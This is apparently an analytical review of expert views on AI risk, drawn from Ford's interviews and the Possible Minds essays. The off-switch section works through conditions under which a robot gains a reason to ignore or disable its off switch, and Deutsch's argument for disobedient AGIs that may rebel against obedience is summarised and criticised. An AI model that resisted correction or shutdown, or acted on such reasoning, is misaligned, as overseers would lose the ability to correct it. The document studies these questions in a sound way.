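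Hinton was not worried about superintelligence, but he saw "a big probability" that something other than AI would wipe out humanity within 100 years. He had in mind nuclear war, or a disgruntled graduate student in a molecular biology lab making a virus that was extremely contagious and lethal and took a long time to cause symptoms. When asked whether the rewards of AI would outweigh the harm, he said he hoped so but didn't know.

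Kurzweil used biotechnology to reassure Ford about AI. He said that scientists had met at Asilomar about 40 years earlier to agree on standards for the new field, and that accidents and abuse had harmed almost nobody since. AI researchers had held a similar meeting there 18 months before the interview. Hinton's example of the graduate student shows why this argument is weak, since a good record so far doesn't rule out one enormous accident or attack. Bostrom would probably not have accepted Hinton's ranking as a reason to neglect AI risk, because his institute, which also had a group working on biological risks, chose its subjects partly by how few other people were studying them.

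Kurzweil's main argument was that people will merge with AI, so "us versus the AIs" is the wrong picture. He said phones already extend our brains, and in the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect our brains directly to computers. He thought people's goals have never been aligned with each other, so the concern should be how people govern themselves. But he also expected AI to reach human level in 2029 and immediately become superhuman, which would be before the brain connections arrive.

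Li said that every new technology or social order has had the potential to disrupt human life in unexpected ways. This is true, but it leaves out Bostrom's point that earlier technologies did not pursue goals of their own.

Hassabis was confident because he thought AI programs had only just begun to do anything interesting and researchers had barely started trying to understand them. He expected most of these programs to stop being "black boxes" within a decade. Researchers would then know how to control them and where their limits were. He thought this better understanding would dispel many of the fears of people who didn't work on the technology.

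Developers need time to do this work. Bostrom wanted whoever built the first superintelligence to be able to stop for six months, or perhaps a couple of years, and check everything before making it more capable than people. In a close race, he said, the winner would be whoever spent the least effort on safety. He suggested that developers make a believable promise to share the benefits, so that they would all have less reason to rush. Hassabis doubted that there was a race in this sense, since the researchers knew one another and published openly.

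### Whether the expected date mattered

One might expect the people who thought AGI was close to be the most worried. Ford's poll can't test this because nearly all the answers were anonymous, but six of the ten gave him at least a rough idea of the timing on the record:

| Interviewee | When | View of the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Open but unworried |
| Hinton | 10 to 100 years, for passing a two-hour Turing test | Open but unworried |
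| Russell | When pressed, in his children's lifetime | Concerned |
| LeCun | Perhaps 50 years, perhaps 100 | Dismissive |
| Ng | A good chance that it would come after his lifetime | Dismissive |
| El Kaliouby | "Many, many, many, many, many years away" | Dismissive |

The three dismissive people all expected a long wait, as one would predict. But Kurzweil, who gave the earliest date, wasn't alarmed, and Russell was concerned even though his answer could mean a wait of 50 years or more. Bostrom and Hassabis gave no date, so Russell is the only concerned person in the comparison. Six people are also too few to show a pattern.

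Ng and LeCun both thought AGI was far enough away that work on its dangers could wait. Russell thought it was prudent to prepare, and to assume that human ingenuity would overcome the obstacles to AGI as it had with nuclear energy. Two people could therefore agree that AGI was 50 years away and still disagree about whether anyone should be working on its dangers.

### Autonomous weapons

Bengio, Hassabis, Hinton and Russell all wanted international limits on fully autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack people without anyone's approval. In July 2018, while Ford was still conducting interviews, more than 160 companies and 2,400 researchers, including several of his interviewees, pledged never to develop such weapons.

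Russell's main argument was that autonomous weapons would let a few people launch a huge attack. Anyone can already attach a small bomb to a remote-controlled drone, but launching ten million of them takes ten million pilots. If the drones need no pilots, five people in a control room could launch them all and, in his example, kill every male between the ages of 12 and 60 in some country. Nuclear weapons have a clear threshold, which no country has crossed since 1945, but an attack with autonomous weapons could grow gradually from ten to a thousand to a million.

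He thought a treaty on autonomous weapons could work. The chemical weapons treaty already requires companies to know who their customers are and to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals. Makers of drones and of chips for self-driving cars could do the same for large orders. People would still build a few autonomous weapons at home, but someone who wants to launch only ten or twenty weapons can probably find enough people to pilot them anyway.

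LeCun completely disagreed that these would be weapons of mass destruction. He expected armies to use AI for precise operations, such as sending a drone to put one person to sleep instead of bombing a whole building. Some armies may behave this way, but that doesn't address Russell's concerns about how many weapons a few people could launch and about buyers with fewer scruples than the Western powers.

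Bengio objected to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. He said machines don't understand right and wrong, so they should not decide whom to kill or whether a judge should send someone back to prison. He had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving toward research on such weapons, and KAIST had since promised to avoid military systems with no human in the loop. He did not object to weapons that destroy killer robots.

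Ford asked Bengio about a security robot that could hold its fire until it was shot, and that might be less racist than a police officer. Bengio said that might be possible one day, but that computers had "absolutely zero clues" about human context. Bostrom wondered what a ban on autonomous weapons should cover. If the rule only required a person to approve each attack, he said, an army could employ a 19-year-old to press a red button whenever the word "Fire" appeared on a screen. He thought it might be more important that somebody is accountable when things go wrong.

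### Manipulation, surveillance and bias

In March 2018, a month after Ford began his interviews, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Hinton said the company had done a lot of damage. Bengio thought using AI to influence people was dangerous for democracy and in some ways immoral. He mentioned a Canadian ban on advertising to children, which exists because their minds are vulnerable, and argued that adults are vulnerable too, or advertising wouldn't work.

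Ng warned that a small group could now sway very large numbers of voters, though he thought the recent US election had more to do with the internet than with AI. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, named economic disruption, bias and the concentration of power when Ford asked him what people should legitimately worry about. He didn't mention political manipulation, and Ford didn't press him on it.

Bengio was also the most direct about surveillance. He said that a government could use the face recognition available in 2018 to build "a Big Brother society in just a few years", and that this could happen in a democracy sliding toward autocracy as well as in China. When Ford asked Ng, the former head of AI research at Baidu, about facial recognition in China, Ng said he wasn't an expert and would leave the question to others. He then spoke more generally about technology giving more power to small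 groups in companies or governments.

Several interviewees were more hopeful about bias. A program picks up prejudices from the data people give it, but Ng pointed out that a programmer can sometimes remove much of a program's gender bias by setting a number to zero, which nobody can do to a person. LeCun also thought machines would be easier to correct than people. Li, less inclined to treat bias as purely technical, thought it was connected with who builds the systems. She had started a program at Stanford that introduced high school girls to AI research.

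El Kaliouby's company, Affectiva, supplied software for reading facial expressions to HireVue, which ranked job applicants from video interviews. She said that Unilever had used the system to cut its hiring time by 90 percent and increase the diversity of its recruits by 16 percent, but HireVue itself published those figures. She also said that the algorithm was blind to gender and ethnicity, but a program that analyzes faces may pick up on either even if it wasn't designed to.

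### Jobs

Ng dismissed the danger of superintelligence, yet he called the loss of jobs the biggest ethical problem facing AI. He complained that hype about killer robots distracted leaders from it. Bengio agreed that the threat to jobs was not overhyped. His only doubt was whether the change would take one decade or three. He said that if people in the 19th century had foreseen the Industrial Revolution and built a modern safety net, they could have spared hundreds of millions of people much misery.

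LeCun did not expect mass unemployment. Economists had told him that a new technology spreads only as fast as people learn to use it, which limits how many people it can leave behind at once. Computers appeared in the 1960s and 1970s but did not raise productivity until the 1990s. He also expected people to pay more for things that other people still made or did themselves. He compared a Blu-ray player, which was full of lasers and fast processors but cost $46, with a handmade ceramic salad bowl that cost about $500. Ford objected that not everyone has a skill that others will pay for.

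Kurzweil relied on history, saying that the number of jobs had risen from 24 million in 1900 to 142 million, or from 31 to 44 percent of the population, even though machines had wiped out most farm work. Ford replied that perhaps half of all workers do fairly predictable work, and that machines were now replacing brainpower as well as muscle. Kurzweil's figures show that earlier predictions of mass unemployment were wrong, but we can't tell from them whether these new machines will affect jobs the way earlier ones did.

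Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, said that technology can lower wages even when it doesn't reduce the number of jobs. Taxi drivers once had to memorize large maps. Satellite navigation made that skill unnecessary, so more people could become drivers, which tended to lower wages. She proposed retraining, and cited a company in Kentucky that taught former coal miners to work with data. Russell thought retraining people as data scientists could help only a few million, because the world does not need a billion data scientists. He hoped that in the long run more people would earn a living by teaching, coaching and consoling others. He pointed out that the world had spent perhaps a trillion dollars on the science and engineering behind the cell phone, and almost nothing on learning how to help people live fulfilling lives.

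### What they wanted from governments

Hinton thought a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was very sensible, and said he had moved to Canada partly because its taxes were higher. Bengio wanted governments to test the idea in experiments. Bostrom supported something like a basic income if superintelligence arrived, because everyone would have shared the risk of building it and so would deserve a share of the gains. Ng preferred to pay unemployed people to study, and worried that unconditional payments would trap more people in low-skilled work. LeCun said every economist he had talked to seemed to oppose a basic income, though they all wanted governments to reduce inequality through taxes and redistribution.

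Bengio didn't trust companies to regulate themselves, since their main aim was profit. He saw a role for AI regulation everywhere, including internationally. Hinton wanted "lots of regulation" but said he was no expert. El Kaliouby wanted an approval process like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. LeCun and Ng wanted rules for particular uses, such as cars and medicine, and saw little sense in regulating AI as a whole.

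Most of the things Bengio wanted to control, including weapons and political advertising, were also particular uses of AI, so the two sides were closer than they sound. Ng's examples came partly from his own business. He complained that California's rules were pushing self-driving car companies out of the state, and he sat on the board of one such company, Drive.ai, which was running its cars in Texas. Li and Rus mainly asked governments to fund research, and Li also asked them to fund education.

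Bostrom wanted rules for drones and self-driving cars but none yet for superintelligence, and he didn't want US presidential candidates to talk about it. He told Ford that nobody yet knew what governments could usefully do, and that if they got involved too early, they might start an arms race in which nobody listened to calls for caution.

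## What the essays in Possible Minds argued

Ford had to bring up the alignment problem himself in nearly every interview. Brockman's essayists were all prompted with Norbert Wiener's 1950 book, in which he described a version of the problem. Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark thought Wiener's warning was more urgent than ever. Pinker thought the danger was imaginary, while Dennett and Hillis cared more about a different danger from the same book.

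### Wiener's warning

Wiener compared a machine that can learn to a genie. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes Wiener's warning that such a machine will "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have, or even in a way they can accept. A program that learns can surprise its programmer even when it has no bugs.

Dominique Dubarle, a French friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that governed whole countries. Wiener replied in 1950 that such a machine would be far too crude to seize control. He was more afraid that machines "helpless by themselves" would help one group of people control everyone else. Dennett (2019) builds his argument on that phrase in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*

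By 1960 Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. Wiener pointed out in *Science* that people may be too slow to step in when a fast machine goes wrong, so they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell took the title of his essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from this sentence. In the manuscript on Epstein Exposed, he traces the existential risk that Musk, Bill Gates, Hawking and Bostrom warned about back to the same problem.

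### Machines that do what they are told

Russell criticized how the AI field defines success. A designer gives the machine an objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell (2022) later called this the "standard model" of AI in *If We Succeed*. Economists and control engineers work in much the same way, with objectives that come from outside. Researchers had become very good at building machines that achieve objectives, but had done little work on how to choose them.

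King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In Russell's view, this is the normal result of leaving something out of an objective. A machine will sacrifice any amount of what its designer left out to get slightly more of what the objective includes. This does little harm when the machine is weak, but becomes more serious as the machine becomes more capable. In a *New York Times* article that The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019) reproduces in part, Russell distinguishes this problem from the Hollywood story of a robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate people.

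The essay also includes the coffee argument that Russell gave Ford. He feared that a superintelligent machine's motive for preserving itself might be "insuperable".

Tegmark's essay, "Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete", is about what people would do in a world with AGI. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply, people would lose their economic importance. Tegmark complained that humanity was hurrying toward this with hardly any plan, or, as he wrote in the manuscript, "drifting like a rudderless ship toward our own obsolescence". He wanted AI developers to study in advance everything that could go wrong, as NASA did before it sent people to the moon, and he objected when others called this scaremongering.

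In his talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark gave the example of the West African black rhino. People drove it to extinction without hating rhinos, because they were more intelligent and had other goals. The example doesn't show how likely the same outcome is with AI, because rhinos did not design people and could not influence what people wanted.

Tallinn was the most alarmed of the essayists. He wrote that progress in AI could set off "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he became interested in the subject in 2007, when he had sold his Skype shares and was looking for something to do. He found an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky predicting that superintelligence would end human civilization. He met Yudkowsky two years later.

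Tallinn called his essay "Dissident Messages". He grew up in Soviet Estonia, where dissidents took a risk by saying in public that the Soviet Union was occupying the country. He saw the warning about AI as the same kind of message. Nobody went to prison for repeating it, but AI researchers had obvious reasons to dislike the idea that their work might kill everyone, and a young researcher who took it seriously could look like a crank. Such a message becomes easier to repeat once a few respected people have said it. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he said that people could now talk about AI safety in public "without being ostracized". His comparison helps explain why so few researchers had spoken up, but it isn't evidence that the warning is true, because people also ignore false warnings.

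### Working out what people want

If people can't write down what they want, a machine might be able to work it out by watching them. Dragan and Griffiths both wrote about this and thought it was harder than it sounds.

Dragan started from the usual mathematical description of a robot, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, and a reward for reaching certain states. This description leaves out people, so a self-driving car built this way treats pedestrians and other drivers as moving obstacles. It may wait forever at a busy junction because it doesn't account for other drivers slowing down if it edges forward. People are also missing from the reward, which the designer has to guess before anyone uses the robot. Dragan concluded that people "will have to formally enter the AI problem definition somewhere".

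Griffiths, a psychologist, wrote about how a machine could infer what people want from what they do. The machine needs what he calls a generative model of human behavior, which describes how people's wishes lead to their actions, so that it can work backward from actions to wishes. The simplest model, which assumes that people always choose what is best for them, soon leads to mistakes. Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every morning, then turns it off and sleeps until eight. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that she enjoys being woken up and then going back to sleep.

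Economists have usually modeled people as rational, while many psychologists have cataloged their errors. Griffiths hoped to combine the two approaches by asking what the best decision would be for someone with limited time and mental capacity. A machine could then recognize some errors as shortcuts instead of mistaking them for what people want. But the same behavior may fit several combinations of wants and errors, and it is hard to see how watching people could be enough to tell which combination is right.

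### The off-switch model

Russell's remedy was to build machines that don't assume they know what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth researcher worked out the mathematics for a very simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

A robot is considering an action but isn't sure of its value, U, to the person it works for. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the person.

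Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The three options then compare as follows:

| What the robot does | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a person who knows the true value | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the robot only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, as the result of waiting minus the better of the other two results. Here it is 6. In general,

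Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and E is an average over everything the robot thinks U might be. They proved that Δ is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This applies even to a very confident robot. If it is 99 percent sure of the +10, acting yields 9.7 on average and waiting yields 9.9.

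The result depends on the robot learning something about the action's value from the person's choice. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of that value, waiting in the first example would yield −1 on average, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

It also depends on the person making few mistakes. Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten. Waiting yields 9 on average and acting yields 10, so the robot has a reason to get around the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task that the toddler doesn't understand, so putting a big red off switch within the toddler's reach would be a bad idea.

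Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose the person chooses wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, and the possible values are still +10 and −20. The robot then does better by waiting until it is about 95 percent sure that the action is good, and above that it does better by ignoring the person. This is a problem for Russell's remedy, because a robot that keeps learning about people will keep getting surer. Once it has learned everything a person can teach it, it has no further reason, on this model, to let that person correct it. Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference.

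Making the robot extremely unsure doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also pointed out that the robot in their model learns about U only from the person at the switch. A robot with other ways of finding out might disable the switch, collect the information, and decide for itself.

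Other researchers have since extended the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)*, on which Russell also worked, drops the assumption that the person knows as much as the robot. In that case the robot may have a reason to avoid the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. If the robot in the first example knows that this particular action is worth +10, while the person knows only the odds, she expects −2 and presses the switch every time, so waiting yields 0 and acting yields 10. A superintelligent machine would nearly always know things that its human supervisors did not.

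The model is still a useful answer to people who said nobody could do serious work on the problem so early. It shows that an off switch can work without force, and it gives fairly exact conditions under which the argument fails. But it assumes a robot that already aims to do what is best for the person, and building one is most of the problem. Developers train neural networks by rewarding certain behavior, and nobody knows how to write a belief about U into one directly.

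### Pinker on intelligence and motives

Pinker thought people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with motivation. Intelligence, he wrote, is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People want to dominate their rivals because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. A machine designed by engineers would not have that history. LeCun made much the same argument to Ford, and Russell's coffee example is a reply to both.

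Pinker also rejected the fear that a machine could cause disaster by pursuing a goal people had given it. He called the stories about paper clips and flooded towns "self-refuting", because they require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. The machine would also have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand a simple request. Pinker argued that balancing several goals and understanding what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to add them.

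But a system can understand a request without being motivated to carry it out as the speaker meant it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what Parliament intended and still look for a loophole. Pinker's first argument strengthens this objection. If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, there is no reason to think it brings a desire to be helpful either, so engineers have to supply the desire to be helpful.

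Pinker's argument about testing was stronger. Deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 percent since their highs in the early twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and designs. Pinker expected the same culture of safety to shape AI. That record is a good reason to expect developers to fix many ordinary faults, but it is less reassuring about a disaster that kills everyone, because all the progress he describes came from learning after accidents.

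He also doubted that any machine could take over suddenly, because it would have to learn about the world one subject at a time, at the speed at which events happen, and would need people to build its processors and power supply. Without their help it would be "an impotent brain in a vat". His advice about an all-powerful computer that nobody could tamper with was "Don't build one." That is sound advice, but it only works if everyone able to build one follows it.

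Pinker applied the same reasoning to surveillance. Rich democracies had for years been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom but hadn't done so, while the Inquisition repressed people with quills and inkwells. He concluded that a society's freedom depends almost entirely on its laws and customs. The history supports his view of what causes repression, but it doesn't show how much more a repressive government can do with the technology, which was Bengio's worry about face recognition.

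### Russell's list of bad reasons

Russell, who had complained to Ford about bad arguments for ignoring the risk, lists several in his essay. Some of the people who had made these arguments were in Ford's book, and some were in Brockman's. Another was Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who argues on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence is not a ladder with superintelligence on a rung above people, and that evolution is not a ladder either.

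| Reason for not worrying | Who gave it | Russell's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can switch the machine off | El Kaliouby | A superintelligent machine would have thought of that too |
| Human-level AI is impossible | Some AI researchers | They are like a bus driver heading for a cliff who promises to run out of fuel first |
| It is too soon to worry | Ng and LeCun | Nobody would say this about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years |
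| The people who worry are Luddites | The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington | Nuclear engineers who want to control a reactor are not against physics |
| A machine clever enough to be dangerous would know better | Brooks and, in part, Pinker | Nobody can discover that the goal of chess is checkmate by studying the board |
| "Smarter than humans" means nothing, because there are many kinds of intelligence | Kelly and, in part, Pinker | Then gorillas have nothing to fear from people |

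The chessboard example is the best of these replies. The same board and pieces can be used for a game in which each player tries to lose, so they don't determine the goal. Brooks had argued that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would understand that it was causing people problems. Russell's answer is that the program might understand the problems fully and give them no weight.

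Russell's asteroid comparison is a weaker reply than the off-switch model to Ng's doubt that useful work was possible yet. Astronomers would know the date of the collision and could calculate what would deflect the asteroid, but nobody in 2018 knew when AGI would arrive or what it would look like. The off-switch model had already been published two years before Ford interviewed Ng.

The gorilla example addresses Kelly's claim that the phrase has no meaning, but not Pinker's more modest point that knowledge takes time to gather. If Pinker is right, a dangerous machine might arrive slowly enough for people to notice what was happening. Russell's argument doesn't depend on a sudden arrival, so he and Pinker could both be right.

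### Deutsch and Dennett on making a person

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) rejected Russell and Pinker's shared assumption that an AGI would be a machine with a goal. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticizing the guesses. Deutsch argued that any machine that could really think would have to do the same. It could question any goal its makers gave it, and in his view this would make it a person.

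Deutsch used chess to explain how an AGI would differ from other AI programs. Every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 had come from focusing the program more narrowly on moves that lead toward a win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move, invent another game, or refuse to play. More narrowing would therefore never turn a chess program into an AGI. Deutsch thought developers would have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which was their usual method. He wanted a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", or DATA.

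Deutsch argued that it would be wrong to build an AGI to obey. He compared it to bringing up a child so that he could never decide for himself how to live. Anyone treated like this would have a right to rebel, he wrote, and sooner or later some would. As a safeguard, he proposed giving AGIs full human rights and bringing them up as members of an open society, where most people keep the law without constantly fearing punishment. He accepted that some AGIs would be criminals, as some people are.

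This conflicts directly with Russell's plan. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell describes machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. They would not need a separate self-protection rule, like the one in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because they would stay in working order only for people's sake. Deutsch would call such a machine a slave if it could think. Russell could reply that serving people takes nothing away from a machine that has no desires for itself.

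Deutsch's least convincing argument was about the relative power of humans and AGIs. He argued that human brains can in principle compute anything an AGI can, and that technology will make up any difference in speed and memory. The first claim follows from the theory of computation, but the second is a prediction about engineering, and AGIs might get the faster hardware long before people do. His trust in upbringing also rests only on human examples. Children are born with evolved social instincts, and nobody knows whether an AGI would have anything similar. Brockman warned in his introduction to the essay that several other contributors would consider the proposal dangerous.

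Dennett agreed that an artificial person was possible but thought nobody should make one. "We're making tools, not colleagues", he wrote, and the great danger was to mistake one for the other. He had once asked his students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The difficulty was that nobody could punish the robot for breaking its word. Prison would hardly bother it, and taking it apart would not kill it if a copy of its software survived. Dennett compared it to Superman, who is too invulnerable to make a credible promise.

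Deutsch replied to this in his own essay. He argued that an AGI that copied itself would have to share its hardware with the copy, leaving less for itself. Courts could also fine an AGI, which would reduce the resources it had to run on. He added that people mostly keep their promises for reasons other than fear. The fines would work on an AGI that wanted more resources and couldn't hide them, which seems a reasonable guess about many AGIs but not all. Dennett had made a similar exception for robots specially built to be vulnerable.

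Dennett also had proposals for existing machines. He thought people were far too quick to see a mind in a program, as they had in the 1960s when they poured out their hearts to Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, which followed a very simple set of rules. He called humanlike touches "false advertising" and wanted the law to hold companies responsible for encouraging too much trust. He also wanted operators of powerful AI systems to be licensed, as pharmacists and crane operators are. To get a license, they would have to pass a reversed Turing test by finding the system's weaknesses and gaps.

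Dennett admitted that keeping machines from becoming agents would "take some doing." Companies have a strong reason to build programs that act on their own, since supervision costs money. Dennett died in April 2024, and at a symposium Tufts held in his honor, most of the experts agreed that conscious AI would not be a good thing, according to Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025). All of them had some connection with him, though a few mainly as opponents in debate.

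### Gopnik's four-year-olds

Gopnik thought both the hopes and the fears about AI went further than the facts supported. In her essay, which Smithsonian Magazine reprinted as *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, she describes AI as largely a set of techniques for finding statistical patterns in large amounts of data. The best systems could not yet do things that four-year-olds find easy.

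Gopnik's example from adult life was junk email. A program can learn to recognize it from thousands of labeled messages, because words like "Nigeria" and "Viagra" keep turning up. Gopnik once received a polite invitation to publish in a scientific journal that had none of the usual signs of junk. She suspected a fraud because she knew how academic publishing worked and why someone might set up a fake journal, and she could check by looking up the editor. After that one email, she expected others like it.

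Children reason in this way very early. In *Scientific American*, Gopnik describes experiments with a machine that switches on when someone puts the right blocks on it. Some machines need only one block, while others need a combination. Preschoolers work out the rule after a few trials, and sometimes they do better than adults. She thinks they combine the evidence with a model of the world they already have, a view that resembles Pearl's argument about causes. Children also choose what to try next and learn from other people.

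This was good evidence that the programs of 2018 learned differently from children. It was weaker evidence about danger, because a machine could be dangerous without learning as a child does. Gopnik was more worried about what people would do with the technology, and she wrote that natural stupidity could cause far more havoc than artificial intelligence.

### Corporations, states and surveillance

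Hillis thought superintelligences with goals of their own already existed. In "The First Machine Intelligences" he describes corporations and nation states as hybrids of people and technology whose actions don't always suit the people who created them. He made an earlier version of the argument in *I Think, Therefore AI* (Hillis, 2015), where he called governments and corporations "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions".

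In *Emergences*, a talk to several of the other essayists, Hillis (2019) explained how the goals drift. Shareholders, employees and customers all influence a corporation, but none of them controls it, and heads of state had told him that they felt just as frustrated. He attributed this to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, since no individual has as many as a large company. Hillis said computers had made the problem worse, because a clerk could once ignore a cruel or senseless company rule, but now the rule is in the software and the clerk can't help even if he wants to.

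Hillis gave Facebook as an example. He said that groups of conspiracy theorists grew out of the way the company made money, though nobody there had decided to encourage them. He added that large companies could follow the details of bills in Congress better than any citizen could, and use this to gain more resources and influence. He asked why people worried about controlling imaginary machines when they could practice on large companies.

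Gopnik replied that people had on average become healthier and safer as states and corporations grew powerful during industrialization, so a powerful organization's goals need not conflict with everyone else's. Hillis answered that it depended on the balance of power, which he thought was shifting toward the corporations. Brooks reminded him that the East India Company had grown huge long before computers. It had done so by training clerks to write and calculate the same way, so that one could replace another anywhere in the company.

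Comparing AI to corporations is useful because it gives centuries of evidence about what happens when an organization pursues a goal too narrowly. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and who think no faster than other people. A superintelligent machine would lack these limits, so learning to control companies might not be enough to control one. Hillis also acknowledged a danger from machines, writing that they might come to see people as minor annoyances, like ants at a picnic.

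Brooks also worried much more about the present than about superintelligence. He called his essay "The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into", and thought the situation was "much more pernicious than even [Wiener's] worst imagined fears". He argued that people had given up their privacy to companies in exchange for free services, and that governments could use the same technology to watch them. Bengio had similar worries about surveillance, although Brooks had a much lower opinion of deep learning than he did.

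### The remaining essays

George Dyson's essay gives a reason to doubt Hassabis's hope that researchers would soon understand their programs. Dyson proposed a law that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, though he noted that people could still build an intelligent system without understanding it. He offered no proof of the law, but if it is true, nobody will be able to check a superintelligent machine's purpose by looking inside it.

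Frank Wilczek thought that artificial intelligence's advantages over natural intelligence were permanent, and that natural intelligence's own advantages would probably disappear. George Church was less concerned with "us-versus-them" than with the rights of all sentient beings, which puts him closer to Deutsch than to Dennett. Venki Ramakrishnan suggested that people fear AI because they believe intelligence is what makes them special.

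Hans Ulrich Obrist described artists who doubt AI's promises, and Caroline Jones wrote about cybernetic artworks that behave in lifelike ways AI could not yet match. The historian Peter Galison wrote about the long search for objectivity in algorithms. David Kaiser, also a historian, argued that Wiener never fully accepted Claude Shannon's idea of information as bits without meaning.

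## The dated forecasts compared with events up to 2026

It is too early to judge Ford's poll. Each of the 18 respondents gave a year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, and as of December 2026 even the earliest, 2029, is still ahead. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, that alone wouldn't prove much, because someone who gives an event a 50 percent chance expects to be wrong half the time. Some of the contributors' other 2018 forecasts are easier to check.

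### What the poll implied about the first eight years

We can use a person's 50 percent year to estimate the chance they would give AGI of arriving by an earlier year, if we guess how they spread the rest of the probability. The simplest guess is that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already. If someone's 50 percent year is m years after 2018, the chance that AGI arrives within n years of 2018 is then 1 − 0.5^(n/m). Kurzweil's 50 percent year was 11 years after 2018, which implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(8/11), or about 40 percent, by 2026.

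| 50 percent year | Implied chance of AGI by 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 (Kurzweil) | 40% |
| 2040 | 22% |
| 2068 | 10% |
| 2099 (the mean) | 7% |
| 2118 | 5% |
| 2200 (Brooks) | 3% |

Doing this for all 18 people and averaging the results gives about 11 percent. That is higher than the 7 percent for the mean date because the four earliest answers account for more than half of the total.

These figures are only an illustration, and Kurzweil would probably reject the assumption behind them. He thinks progress is exponential, so he would put most of the probability close to 2029 and very little in 2019.

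Eight years without AGI would count only slightly against the poll's early dates, far less than AGI's arrival by 2026 would count against the late ones. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2026, the evidence favors Brooks over Kurzweil by only about 1.6 to 1, because Brooks's answer gave that outcome a 97 percent chance and Kurzweil's gave it 60 percent. If AGI has arrived, the evidence favors Kurzweil by about 13 to 1.

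### Hinton and the two-hour Turing test

Ford asked Hinton when a machine might pass a Turing test that lasted two hours instead of five minutes. Hinton saw a reasonable chance that it would happen in 10 to 100 years, and "a very small probability" that it would happen "before the end of the next decade" (p. 89 of the Packt Publishing edition). In 2018 "the next decade" most naturally meant the 2020s, which end in December 2029. He might instead have meant the next ten years, since he had just used ten years as the start of his range, and then the deadline would be 2028. Under either reading the deadline is still ahead, but we can check whether a machine has already passed a two-hour test.

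Machines have passed the five-minute version of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge exchanged messages with a hidden person and a hidden program at the same time, then picked which one was the person. A program that nobody could tell from a person would be picked half the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot included to check that the judges were paying attention, 23 percent.

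Jones and Bergen had told the two successful models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that without this character, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of the time and LLaMa 38 percent. The 126 students and 158 online volunteers who took part mostly made small talk, and judges tended to trust partners who made typing mistakes or didn't know things. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test was increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

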